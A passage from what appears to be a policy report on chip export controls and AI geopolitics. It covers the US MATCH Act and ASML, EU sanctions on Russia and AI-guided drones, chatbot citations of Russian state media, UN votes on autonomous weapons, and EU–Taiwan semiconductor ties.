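- If an ally has not, the United States applies the same restrictions to that country's exports itself.

Factories in China that foreign companies already own are exempt, which would spare firms such as Samsung. The law would lapse after five years.

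The last step relies on an expanded form of the foreign direct product rule. Under the bill, the United States can claim jurisdiction over a foreign machine if American technology helped to make it, if it contains any controlled American part, or if it contains a chip presumably designed or made with American tools. Almost every modern machine meets at least one of these conditions. Officials could also restrict the use of essential American components, and ASML's DUV machines depend on light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego. If ASML defied the rule, the United States could in theory fine it, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology.

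Pushback from allies and American companies softened the bill within weeks. The replacement text for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), gave allies 240 days, with up to 60 more. It required licences for servicing but dropped the instruction to refuse them. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported that the countrywide restriction on DUV immersion machines survived. The committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. The Senate's version kept the 150 days, with up to 90 more.

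The bill then stalled until November, when a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China, weakened Nvidia's influence in Washington. In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (2026), Nick Reiners argues that this revived the bill, which had looked unlikely to pass. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the senior lawmakers to agree to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The agreed version again requires licences for servicing instead of banning it. The final text was not public as of 4 December, so its deadline could still differ from the 150 days given in most reports.

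Dutch ministers have rejected any version of the bill that would impose controls from outside. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was working to stop it from passing. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it highly ill-advised, and unnecessary because rules and agreements already exist, and promised to write to Congress, according to UA.News' *Прем’єр Нідерландів назвав законопроєкт США про чипи вкрай необачним*. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at the meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The French minister said at the meeting that the EU would "have a response" if the law hurt companies such as ASML, The Straits Times reported.

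This support came late. For months, European officials had counted on President Trump, who likes making deals, to keep the bill from passing. When they raised the bill with the White House, it told them that Congress wanted it and the administration did not. Politico asked Pete Ricketts, the senator leading the effort, whether he would accept softer terms to protect European industry, and he said "no". In the closed-door discussion on 30 November, before he criticised the bill in public, Šefčovič urged the ministers to keep their voices down, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

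Any European countermeasure would put ASML in an awkward position. The EU has a blocking statute that can forbid European companies from obeying certain foreign laws, and since 2023 it has had an instrument for trade measures against governments that use economic pressure. But ASML would still need American parts if the EU ordered it to ignore American rules. In 2026 China adopted decrees that allow heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could therefore be penalized in China for cancelling a repair visit to Shanghai that American law forbids.

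Reiners expects the White House to have some discretion over how strictly it applies the law, and Trump has wanted good relations with Xi Jinping. That could spare ASML for a time, but a large part of its business would depend on the judgement of each American administration.

### ASML's sales to China

Reports give very different figures for how much ASML depends on China, partly because some count all of its sales and others count only machine sales. About three quarters of its revenue comes from machines and the rest from services, according to *ASML Aktie* (2026), an article on the German investor site aktiencheck.de. The figures below for 2022 to 2024 come from ASML's annual reports.

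| Year | China's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | Total sales |
| 2023 | 26% | Total sales |
| 2024 | 36% | Total sales |
| 2025 | 29% | Total sales |
| 2025 | 33% | Probably machine sales only |
| 2026 (forecast) | about 20% | Total sales |

*Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) gives the 29% for 2025 as a share of total net sales. IO+ describes the 33% as a share of revenue, but it appears to be a share of machine sales. ASML's total sales in 2025 were €32.7 billion, so 29% is about €9.5 billion. If machines brought in three quarters of the total, 33% of machine sales is about €8.1 billion. The difference of €1.4 billion is close to the $1 billion to $1.5 billion that commentators usually give for ASML's service revenue in China.

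ASML's sales to China have barely shrunk in euros, even though China's share of the total is falling in 2026. ASML expects total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion, according to aktiencheck.de's other *ASML Aktie* article, so China's 20% share would be around €9 billion. The share is falling because sales elsewhere have grown as the AI boom drives orders.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15% and operating income by 16 to 17%. Services bring in about 25% of ASML's revenue worldwide, so lost servicing alone cannot explain the fall in revenue unless China pays for more than half of all services. Dassen's estimate presumably includes lost sales of new machines, which Chinese factories would not buy if nobody could maintain them. The softer version of the bill would cost ASML less, depending on how many licences American officials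 granted.

ASML might offset some of its lost sales to China by offering those delivery slots to other customers, because it does not expect its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 to meet demand. That would work better for EUV machines, which AI chipmakers want most, than for the DUV machines China buys. ASML's shares fell about 6% in one day in late November, partly because investors were worried and partly because of a general sell-off in chip equipment shares.

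### Whether the controls have held China back

The limits have succeeded most clearly with EUV machines. ASML has never shipped one to China, and no Chinese factory is known to make chips with one. The limits on DUV machines have had much less effect, because each round came with a warning that gave Chinese chipmakers time to buy ahead. They bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are thought to be running in China. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% to 36% in two years, which is consistent with early buying, although part of the rise came from older orders that ASML had been too busy to fill. According to IO+, China's main makers of memory chips, CXMT and YMTC, have stored enough machines for three years of expansion.

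A ban on new sales would therefore take years to have much effect. Ending servicing would matter sooner, because without ASML's engineers and parts the share of working chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. The late change to the MATCH Act is important because it replaced a ban on servicing, which would have disrupted factories that are already running, with a licence requirement that lets American officials decide whether to allow servicing.

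Public evidence on China's AI chip output is thin, and some of it is old. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's newest Ascend chips were usable, up from about 20% a year before. That June, a senior US export official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, when Nvidia was selling millions. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, which suggests that the gap has stayed very large. Huawei had also obtained a large stock of processors from TSMC through an intermediary before TSMC stopped deliveries in 2024, so its early sales overstate what Chinese factories could make.

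Smuggling and rented chips make up some of the shortfall. Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, and the Megaspeed case suggests that enforcement was weak. The defence bill is also due to include the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to track their location or inventory. China also buys some chips legally. The Trump administration allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the best, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Nvidia has since stopped selling it to China, but earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. Dutch critics ask why ASML should give up sales of older machines while an American company sells finished AI chips.

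The gap between the best American and Chinese models should be the most telling measure of the controls' effect, but it is hard to interpret. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with no clear long-term trend, while Washington and its allies repeatedly tightened controls. A steady gap could mean either that the controls have failed or that China would have caught up without them, because nobody can observe how Chinese industry would have developed with unlimited chips. Limited compute may also have less effect on the quality of a laboratory's best model than on how many customers it can serve and how many experiments it can run.

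### Buying time or speeding up substitutes

Supporters of tighter limits can point out that China has no domestic equivalent of ASML's DUV machines for volume manufacturing. The DUV machine from SMEE, the leading Chinese maker of lithography equipment, remains unconfirmed in production use, according to Tom's Hardware. The FDD Action group calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, expects Beijing to use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market, whatever the Dutch decide.

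Opponents reply that a ban would speed up China's development of competing technology. Dassen made this argument about the MATCH Act in October, and the Dutch government says much the same. A factory that can buy a proven Dutch machine has little reason to risk its output on an untested Chinese one, but once the Dutch machine is unavailable, the factory becomes a customer and a test site for the Chinese maker. If servicing were cut off, Chinese engineers might also take apart and copy the scanners they have. Chinese designs took nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, helped by American limits on what Nvidia could sell there. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that generated EUV light. It had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for doing so was 2028, but people close to the project thought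 2030 was more realistic.

Both Dassen and Moolenaar have an interest in their conclusions, and the evidence partly supports each. The prototype shows that China is working hard on a substitute, but not that controls caused the effort. The State Council had already named high-end chips and equipment as weaknesses in 2017, two years before the Dutch blocked an EUV sale. Controls have probably added money and urgency to a programme that China would have pursued anyway. Seven years after that sale fell through, Chinese factories still print their best chips with imported DUV machines, so the evidence better supports the view that EUV controls delay China. The case is weaker for controls on older DUV machines, since China already has hundreds of them and the technology is easier to copy.

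The value of the time depends on what someone expects to happen in it. An American official who thinks the next three years of AI will settle the military balance can accept a stronger Chinese tool industry in the 2030s. ASML's shareholders and the Dutch treasury would bear more of that later cost. Reiners observes that European governments do not share Washington's interest in undermining China's AI sector, and that Europe benefits when Chinese developers compete with closed American ones. These governments do have their own reasons to keep advanced chips away from Chinese and Russian weapons makers, and the Dutch government defends its case-by-case licences on those grounds.

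Europe also risks retaliation. China limited rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American trade measures, and the limits hurt European companies too. Reiners thinks Beijing might make an example of the Netherlands if ASML stopped servicing Chinese customers' machines. The Dutch government has seen no sign of this so far, and its minister said after talks with Chinese officials that Beijing regarded the MATCH Act as America's doing.

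## Russia's war, sanctions and military AI, 2022 to 2026

The EU sells China most goods and withholds a few machines, but since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 it has done nearly the reverse with Russia, banning exports even of toy drones and video-game controllers. Russia does not build models that compete with the best American or Chinese ones, but its army uses AI, often running on Western chips, in a war on the EU's border.

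### Models, computing power and control

Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI, which produces text and images, according to one semi-official Russian estimate. That gap is several times as long as China's own lag behind the United States. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* takes the estimate from the website of a government-linked centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics.

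Russia's two main AI developers are Sberbank, a state-owned bank that makes the chatbot GigaChat, and Yandex, an internet company. In November 2026 Sberbank's head, Herman Gref, presented a new version of GigaChat and said it nearly matched leading Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. Glavcom's *Війна проти України руйнує амбіції Путіна* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of New York Times reporting, adds that many Russian companies still prefer American and Chinese models. One of GigaChat's developers told the newspaper that the security services check whether its answers respect "traditional values". The chatbot refuses to give specific examples of what Putin's opponents say against him.

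Much Russian AI work starts from other countries' models. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that Russian developers adapt open-weight models for government and military use, including Meta's Llama, China's Qwen and DeepSeek, and Mistral's models. Because it released those models' weights openly, Mistral has helped Russia without selling it anything.

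Russia has little computing power of its own. Its national AI strategy, updated in 2024, aims to raise the total from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) by 2030. Reaching that speed takes about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the low precision common in AI training, or about 15,000 at the high precision used in scientific supercomputing. At either precision, the 2030 target for the whole country is far below the capacity planned for the single Portuguese site at Sines.

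Russia is also short of electricity. Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi* puts Russia's total data centre capacity at 1.8 gigawatts, against 30.9 in China and 50.4 in the United States. The Moscow region expected to add 66 megawatts in 2026, a third of the planned amount. In October, Ukrainian drones hit Yandex and Sberbank data centres with about 11% of national capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex permanently lost about 3% of the affected cloud customers' data, and full repairs could take six months. Putin has since approved a programme to build data centres in the coal regions of Kuzbass and Yakutia, far from the front, where old mines and quarries might shelter them.

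The state has responded to these weaknesses by taking more control. In November 2025 Putin ordered the creation of a national AI headquarters to push generative AI into every region and industry, complaining that existing working groups lacked the power to do so. It was unclear what would happen to a similar body the government had set up in 2023. In February 2026 he created a presidential commission on AI, whose members include the defence minister, the head of the FSB security service and representatives of Yandex. A law he signed in July lets developers of large models apply for "sovereign" or "national" status. To get it, they must show that the model complies with Russian law and traditional "spiritual and moral values", as The Insider's *Путин: На всех смартфонах в России должно появиться «окно выбора» ИИ-приложений* (2026) reports.

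Russia's AI hardware is less independent of foreign suppliers. In December 2025 the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers unveiled what it called the country's most powerful AI platform. The platform's data sheet lists Intel processors and up to 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which nobody may legally export to Russia. The company's founder admitted earlier that year that "for now, we are on foreign chips". The data sheet does not show how many of these machines exist. Russia hopes to master 28-nanometre chipmaking, a technology that dates from 2011, by 2030.

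Putin has moved away from his 2017 claim that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. In November 2026, according to TASS's *President Putin’s key statements at AI Journey conference*, he said that the situation had changed radically and that even the latest AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority. He still wants Russian models because he fears that a foreign supplier could press a button so that "everything stops working altogether". Mint's *Russia’s AI ambitions marred by Ukraine war, labour shortage, western sanctions* describes unease in Russia about relying too much on Chinese technology.

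### What the EU forbids

The EU's technology sanctions are based on a regulation from 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea. EU governments have expanded it in a series of packages since 2022. The banned goods now include semiconductors, machine tools, drone engines and thermal cameras, as well as the laptops and hobby drones that soldiers use, according to the European Commission's *Goods, services with military and civil purpose (“dual-use goods and services”)*.

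Because Russian companies could otherwise rent computing power in Europe, the EU restricts services as well. On 22 January 2026 the Commission published guidance on what the restrictions cover, which Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Sanctions Update*, a law firm's summary, sets out:

- **AI models.** European companies may not give Russian customers access to hosted models, whether these produce text, images or video.
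- **AI platforms.** They may not provide online tools for training, adapting or running models.
- **Computing power.** They may not rent out clusters of AI chips, time on supercomputers or access to quantum computers.

The EU guidance bans whole types of service, while the later American rule on rented chips sets a threshold. The EU ban is weakest against open-weight models, because a Russian engineer who has downloaded a Mistral model can run it on a computer in Moscow without any service from Europe.

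The 20th package, of 23 April 2026, put 60 more organisations under tighter export limits, including some in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, China, Hong Kong and Thailand. It also barred European companies from managing Russian clients' cybersecurity, and European universities and companies that do research from accepting Russian money (Caponetti, 2026, *Overview of EU sanctions against Russia and Belarus*). The 21st package followed in July. According to the EEAS's *Brick by brick, the EU is dismantling Russia's war economy*, it covered 51 more organisations, added export restrictions on technology and components, and included measures against the production of long-range drones.

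On 12 October EU foreign ministers made the largest single addition to the sanctions list since the invasion. ProTV's *UE aprobă cel mai mare pachet de sancțiuni individuale împotriva Rusiei* counts 826 companies and 743 people, including suppliers of microchips, radar and navigation equipment. The EU froze their assets and barred Europeans from providing them with money. More than half of those listed have ties to ballistic missile production, according to Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026). News outlets have called both these listings and a separate Commission proposal on banks, energy services and ships the "22nd package".

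### Closing the routes through other countries

An EU exporter that may not ship a circuit board to Russia can still ship it to a trader in Central Asia, who can send it on. The EU has tried to close this route in four steps, each giving officials more power to act before the goods leave.

The EU banned indirect exports to Russia in 2022. From 2023, it required exporters of certain goods to include a contract clause forbidding buyers to resell them to Russia. Because a dishonest buyer can sign the clause and resell anyway, the exporter also remains liable if it fails to check the buyer properly. The 18th sanctions package, of July 2025, let national authorities demand a licence for a shipment to any country if they have reason to believe the goods will end up in Russia.

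The fourth step restricts exports to an entire country. The EU created this power in 2023 as a last resort and first used it in April 2026, against Kyrgyzstan. European companies may no longer sell certain metalworking machines or some data-transmission equipment there. EU figures show that European exports of dual-use technology to Kyrgyzstan had risen by nearly 800% since the invasion, while Kyrgyz exports of sanctioned technology to Russia had risen by 1,200%. Goedemans (2026), in *EU targets Kyrgyzstan as Brussels seeks to prevent Russian sanctions evasion*, reports both figures without the amounts behind them, so the trade may still be small. The pattern is still suspicious, and the EU's sanctions envoy said that Kyrgyz firms were importing some of these goods only to re-export them. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, called the trade a legitimate pursuit of Kyrgyzstan's national interests.

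Shipping records can identify individual traders that supply Russia. Kharon, a company that sells research on sanctions risks, found that a firm called Chip Space Electronics had sent European electronic parts to at least three Russian buyers between June and December 2023. Some of the parts were on a list of items that Russia is thought to want most for its weapons. A second firm at the same address had shipped similar goods and was not on any government's sanctions list, so sanctioning one trader may do little if another at the same address can keep operating.

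### Parts recovered from Russian drones

Wreckage is the most direct evidence of which foreign parts still reach Russia despite sanctions. Ukraine's military intelligence service keeps a public database of foreign parts found in Russian weapons, which had more than 5,350 entries by January 2026. Bondar selected the 705 parts that came from drones and could support onboard AI (processors, memory and sensors), and sorted them by the location of the manufacturer's head office.

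| Type of part | Number | Main countries of the manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | United States 57%, Switzerland 23%, Netherlands 8% |
| Memory | 122 | United States 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | United States 38%, China 16%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 14% |

American companies made more than half of the parts, and Chinese companies less than 9%. Swiss and Dutch companies together made about 31% of the processors (some 140). Most of the Swiss processors probably came from STMicroelectronics, which has its head office near Geneva but many of its factories in France and Italy. European chips therefore matter more in these drones than Europe's small share of world chip production would suggest.

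The count is not a random sample, because Ukrainian investigators can list only the parts they recover and identify. Bondar included every processor that could in theory run AI, though many may only have kept a drone level. A part found in 2025 may also have been made before the invasion.

In individual cases, date markings can show whether a part was made before or after the export bans. In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots that costs several hundred dollars, in a new Russian cruise missile. The computer's markings dated it to March 2025, three years after the sweeping bans. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia denies selling the product in Russia, and says that resellers offer it widely and that it cannot track each one.

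None of this evidence measures how many weapons Russia failed to build because it lacked parts. The sanctions have probably limited large data centres more than drones. A drone needs only one small computer, which fits in a coat pocket and has thousands of legitimate buyers. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of powerful chips, along with spare parts and technical support, which is much harder to smuggle. Russia has no data centres on that scale partly because of sanctions, but also because the war takes up money and many engineers have left the country.

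### China as supplier and go-between

China matters more than its small share of the parts in the table suggests, because Bondar's figures count an American processor as American even if it reaches a Russian factory through a trader in Hong Kong. She concludes that China has been the main channel for critical chips since 2022. Estimates of its share differ because they count different things. Bloomberg reported that China accounted for up to 90% of Russia's imports of sanctioned technology, and Ukrainian authorities say that about 60% of the foreign parts found in Russian weapons arrive through China.

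China also supplies goods of its own. The V2U, a Russian attack drone, has Chinese motors and batteries, and a Chinese circuit board connects its Nvidia computer to the rest of the aircraft.

The accusations became more serious in May 2026, when Reuters reported that the Chinese army had secretly trained about 200 Russian soldiers in subjects including drones, electronic warfare and mine clearance. NTD's *EU Confirms Chinese Military Training of Russian Forces, Imposes Sanctions* (2026) dates this training to late 2024, but late 2025 is more likely, because NTD also describes a July 2025 agreement on the training and Russian reports on the sessions from late 2025. Many of the trainees were instructors who could pass on what they learned, and European intelligence officials said some had since fought in Ukraine.

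On 15 June Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said that the EU had verified reports of the training, but she did not explain how. She called Beijing "a decisive enabler of Russia's war", and the EU imposed sanctions on three more companies the same day. It accused Shenzhen Minghuaxin of exporting parts to Russian drone makers, Xinxiang Richful of supplying chemical additives for military equipment, and Hong Kong-based Nord Axis of shipping Russian oil. The EU had already put twelve organisations from mainland China and Hong Kong under tighter export limits in October 2025.

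The Chinese government maintains that it is neutral in the war. Kallas's accusation is hard to reconcile with that, though the EU has published no evidence for the accusation. European sanctions have so far targeted individual Chinese companies, whereas the measure against Kyrgyzstan covers certain exports to the whole country. A similar measure against China would affect far more trade and invite retaliation.

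### What AI does in the drones

Most military drones depend on a radio link to a pilot and on satellite navigation, and both armies jam these signals. AI lets drones operate without them to varying degrees, though manufacturers often exaggerate how autonomous their drones are.

The simplest and most common use of AI in drones is to guide the last part of the flight. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and software on the drone keeps the target in view and steers towards it if the link fails. In Russia's Molniya, a drone made of foam and plywood, the software follows a moving shape that stands out from the background, without recognising what it is. A basic Molniya costs about $300, compared with around $50,000 for the Lancet, an older and more sophisticated attack drone. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model and 400 Lancets. Volunteers designed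 the Molniya in garage workshops, and the state paid for mass production after it had worked at the front.

AI can also search video from reconnaissance drones for vehicles or positions, leaving a person to decide whether to strike. The Lancet's makers appear to use the same software in civilian drones that inspect pipelines and look for forest fires.

The V2U drone goes furthest toward autonomy. Examples that Ukraine intercepted in mid-2025 carried a modem for contact with an operator, but those from October and November had none. Bondar takes this as a sign that the drone now navigates and chooses targets by itself. She is more sceptical about large coordinated swarms. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted them since 2021, but she found no evidence that it had ever fielded one.

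*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, June 2025) described a race between the Russian and Ukrainian armies to reduce their dependence on human pilots. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Ukrainian officials and specialists, its operators sent it towards the station and it chose its own target on the final stretch. It had apparently been trained to recognise propane tanks, but failed to get around a building on the way. The specialists cite unencrypted files listing the kinds of object the software should attack, and the lack of remote-control antennas on such drones. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the Ukrainian side, although Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered hardware was its own.

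Russia's narrow focus helps explain how it could develop an AI attack drone despite being so far behind in large models. Dubow (2026) argues in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that the country has invested in specific military uses instead of general-purpose systems. A program that recognises a fuel tank is far smaller than a chatbot, and developers can build it from free software.

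Ukraine uses AI for much the same purposes. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* summarises an earlier report by Bondar, which found that such software can often cut the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. Ukraine also relies increasingly on ground robots, which completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026. In April, President Zelensky said that drones and robots had captured a Russian position without any infantry, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

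### Europe rearms

The war reversed decades of restraint in European defence budgets. The EU's European Defence Agency put the 27 members' spending at €343 billion for 2024, 19% more than in 2023. In June 2025 the NATO allies, who include most EU members, agreed to aim to spend 5% of national income by 2035, with 3.5% for core defence and the rest for related needs such as infrastructure and cybersecurity.

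EU policy on military AI changed along with the budgets. A Commission white paper of March 2025 listed seven priorities for European defence, including drones and a category that combined AI, quantum technology, cyber and electronic warfare. Two months later the EU set up SAFE, a €150 billion loan scheme for arms purchases that covers both. Components from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few close partners may normally account for no more than 35% of the cost of the equipment it finances. This rule treats Ukraine's drone industry as part of Europe's own and limits purchases from the United States as well as China. The AI Act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes, so each government decides how much autonomy its weapons may have.

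### Russian state media in chatbot answers

The EU has banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik since March 2022, and the 20th sanctions package extended the broadcasting ban to websites that copy banned outlets. Chatbots offer another way for the same material to reach Europeans. *Talking Points* (2025), a study by the London-based Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with 300 queries about the war in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The queries covered five topics, including peace talks, refugees and war crimes. Some were neutral, some assumed a pro-Russian view, and some asked outright for material to support one.

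About 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. The share was around a tenth for neutral questions and a quarter for the most slanted ones, so users who already leaned towards Moscow's view saw more of its media. A chatbot may quote a Russian outlet to report what the Kremlin claims, so a citation is not necessarily an endorsement. The test dates from July 2025, and developers have since replaced the models.

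In a November 2026 speech, Putin warned that a model trained on foreign values passes them on to millions of people without their noticing. He asked Russian institutions to digitise more "reliable data" for Russian models.

### Russia at the United Nations

Russia has resisted new international rules on military AI. In 2023 it voted against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), the Russian delegate explained the vote by saying that the text would undermine work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. States have discussed autonomous weapons under that treaty for years. Decisions there require consensus, so Russia can block them, which it cannot do in the General Assembly.

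Support for new rules is broad. In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, the resolution asked negotiators under the convention to finish the elements of an agreement, with a view to future negotiations.

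Russia opposed two further resolutions that day, and this time the United States joined it. One, on military AI in general, passed by 166 votes to 5. The other, which called on nuclear powers to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation objected to anything that might lead to global control of AI. The United States had voted for a similar text on military AI a year earlier, so European governments can no longer assume that it will side with them against Russia on this subject.

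There is a practical case for leaving Russia out of AI agreements. Russia can block decisions that need consensus, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Many Europeans would also object to making rules with a government waging a war of conquest, and would doubt that it would keep them. Russia's absence would do little harm to an agreement on training frontier models, because it lacks both the chips and the electricity to compete in training them.

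The case for including Russia in an agreement to limit AI is strongest for weapons. Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, and Putin's arms programme for 2027 to 2036 provides for AI in the nuclear forces. Russia also seems to be using autonomous drones already. If other countries agreed to limits without Russia, their armies might have to face weapons they had given up, and few governments near the Russian border would accept that.

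## Taiwan between Europe and China, 2021 to 2026

After the wars in Ukraine and Iran, European officials worry that the next large conflict could break out around Taiwan, a self-governing democracy that China claims as its territory. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there would quickly damage European industry. The EU has no diplomatic relations with Taiwan and little military power in the region, and it struggles even to agree to discuss the subject.

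### What the One China policy allows

Under its One China policy, the EU recognises the government in Beijing as the only legal government of China. It therefore does not treat Taiwan as a state and has no embassy in Taipei. The policy allows trade, investment and research. The EU runs an economic and trade office in Taipei and holds regular talks with Taiwan on trade and investment. Sixteen of the 27 member states also have offices there, according to *Semiconductors in EU–Taiwan Relations* (Duchâtel, 2026), a study based on forty interviews in Europe and Taiwan.

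Beijing's own "one-China principle" goes further. It holds that Taiwan is part of China and that other countries may have only non-official contact with it, according to *Lithuania reportedly seeks Taiwan island office renaming* in the state newspaper Global Times. Brussels and Beijing can therefore both endorse "one China" while disagreeing about which contacts it permits. Beijing objects most to anything that makes Taiwan look like a country, so Taiwan's offices in Europe are usually named after its capital, Taipei.

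### Lithuania and the name of an office

Lithuania broke with that custom in 2021, when it let Taiwan open a "Taiwanese Representative Office" in Vilnius. China downgraded diplomatic relations and removed Lithuania from its customs system, so Lithuanian exporters could no longer send goods to China. The EU replied that Lithuania had not violated the One China policy and complained to the World Trade Organization, but the case ended without a ruling. The office is still the only one in Europe with "Taiwanese" in its name, according to UA.News' *Lithuania asked Taipei to rename its representation in Vilnius*.

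Taiwan promised the region a $200 million investment fund and a $1 billion credit programme. Duchâtel found that by spring 2026 only about $50 million from the fund had reached companies in Lithuania, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, and hardly any of it had gone into chips. The main chip project was a €14 million deal to transfer Taiwanese manufacturing technology to a Lithuanian firm, Teltonika. It stalled in 2024 because of poor infrastructure and delays in rezoning land, which China did not cause.

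Lithuania's government has tried to repair relations with China since the Social Democrats took power in 2024. On 24 September 2026, its diplomats gave the head of the Taiwanese office in Vilnius an informal document asking for the office to be renamed by 1 October, China's national day. In exchange they offered an investment agreement, talks on double taxation and possibly a special envoy for Taiwan, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian ministry urges Taiwan to rename Vilnius office* (2026). Taiwan refused because both sides had agreed on the name in 2021. Lithuania's president and prime minister then said Lithuania might act alone, and the prime minister said he was considering revoking the office's status (The Standard's *Lithuania threatens to revoke Taiwan office status to mend China ties*).

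On 1 December the president's chief foreign policy adviser said that Lithuania did not want to close the office and called a new name "a very small matter" (Daily Baltic, *Lithuania says Taiwan office can stay under a new name*, 2026). But the Conservative leader said that renaming the office would hand China another diplomatic victory, and the Liberal leader would not rule out seeking the foreign minister's impeachment over it (Daily Baltic, *Taiwanese office in Vilnius says it will not change its name*, 2026). It is unclear whether a new name would satisfy Beijing. Jian Junbo, a scholar at Fudan University, said that China wanted concrete action and that "elegant" wording would not settle the dispute (Global Times, *Lithuanian presidential aide calls on Taiwan region to rename office*).

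The case showed other governments that China could cut off an EU member's exports despite the single market, and that Taiwan's money would not make up for the loss. It helped win support for the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which the EU adopted in 2023. It also suggested that symbolic gestures toward Taiwan can provoke more retaliation from China than major business deals do. Germany has since put €5 billion into a Taiwanese-led chip factory without facing a comparable trade ban. Duchâtel argues that Europeans often exaggerate how strongly China would react to ordinary business with Taiwan.

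Such fears have still affected large deals. In early 2022 the German government let the deadline pass for approving the €4.4 billion takeover of Siltronic, a German maker of silicon wafers, by Taiwan's GlobalWafers. It said it had run out of time because China's competition authority had approved the deal late. Duchâtel thinks the government also worried that a Taiwanese owner would leave the company exposed to Chinese pressure or to a war.

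### Chips one way, machines the other

Trade between the EU and Taiwan reached €71.9 billion in 2024. Chips and other electronic components made up about 23% of Taiwan's exports to the EU, and machinery and appliances nearly 40% of its imports from the EU. Duchâtel's count of chips below 7 nanometres matches the usual estimate that Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. In Dagens PS' *Kina-Taiwan*, Marcin Jerzewski, head of the Taipei office of the European Values Center, a Prague think tank, gives a lower figure of over 60% for the most advanced logic chips, which process data. The two estimates probably define "most advanced" differently, but under either one, no other place could replace Taiwan quickly.

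Taiwan's factories depend on European suppliers in return:

- **ASML** supplies the EUV machines that TSMC needs for its best chips, and employs nearly 2,500 people in Taiwan. Its site at Linkou, an investment of about €900 million, maintains the light-collecting mirrors of EUV machines for customers around the world.
- **Air Liquide**, a French company, makes ultra-pure gases in Taiwan and pipes some of them straight into TSMC's production halls. It has invested over $1.1 billion there since 2019.
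- **Merck**, a German company, is building a €500 million site in Kaohsiung for materials such as photoresists, the light-sensitive films used in lithography.

This mutual dependence gives Europe less influence than it might seem to. The same three companies supply TSMC's new factories in Arizona and Japan, and they would lose one of their best customers if they withheld supplies. Taiwan's attention has also moved to the United States, which took 30.9% of its exports in 2025. The value of those exports rose 78% in one year because of demand for AI servers. In a trade agreement of January 2026, Taiwanese companies committed to invest at least $250 billion in American production. Taiwanese investment in the EU had tripled in five years but was still only €14 billion in June 2025.

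### What TSMC will make in Dresden

TSMC's largest European project is a factory in Dresden, run by a joint venture called ESMC. TSMC owns 70% of ESMC, and the chip companies Infineon and NXP and the industrial group Bosch own 10% each. The factory costs about €10 billion, and the German government is paying half.

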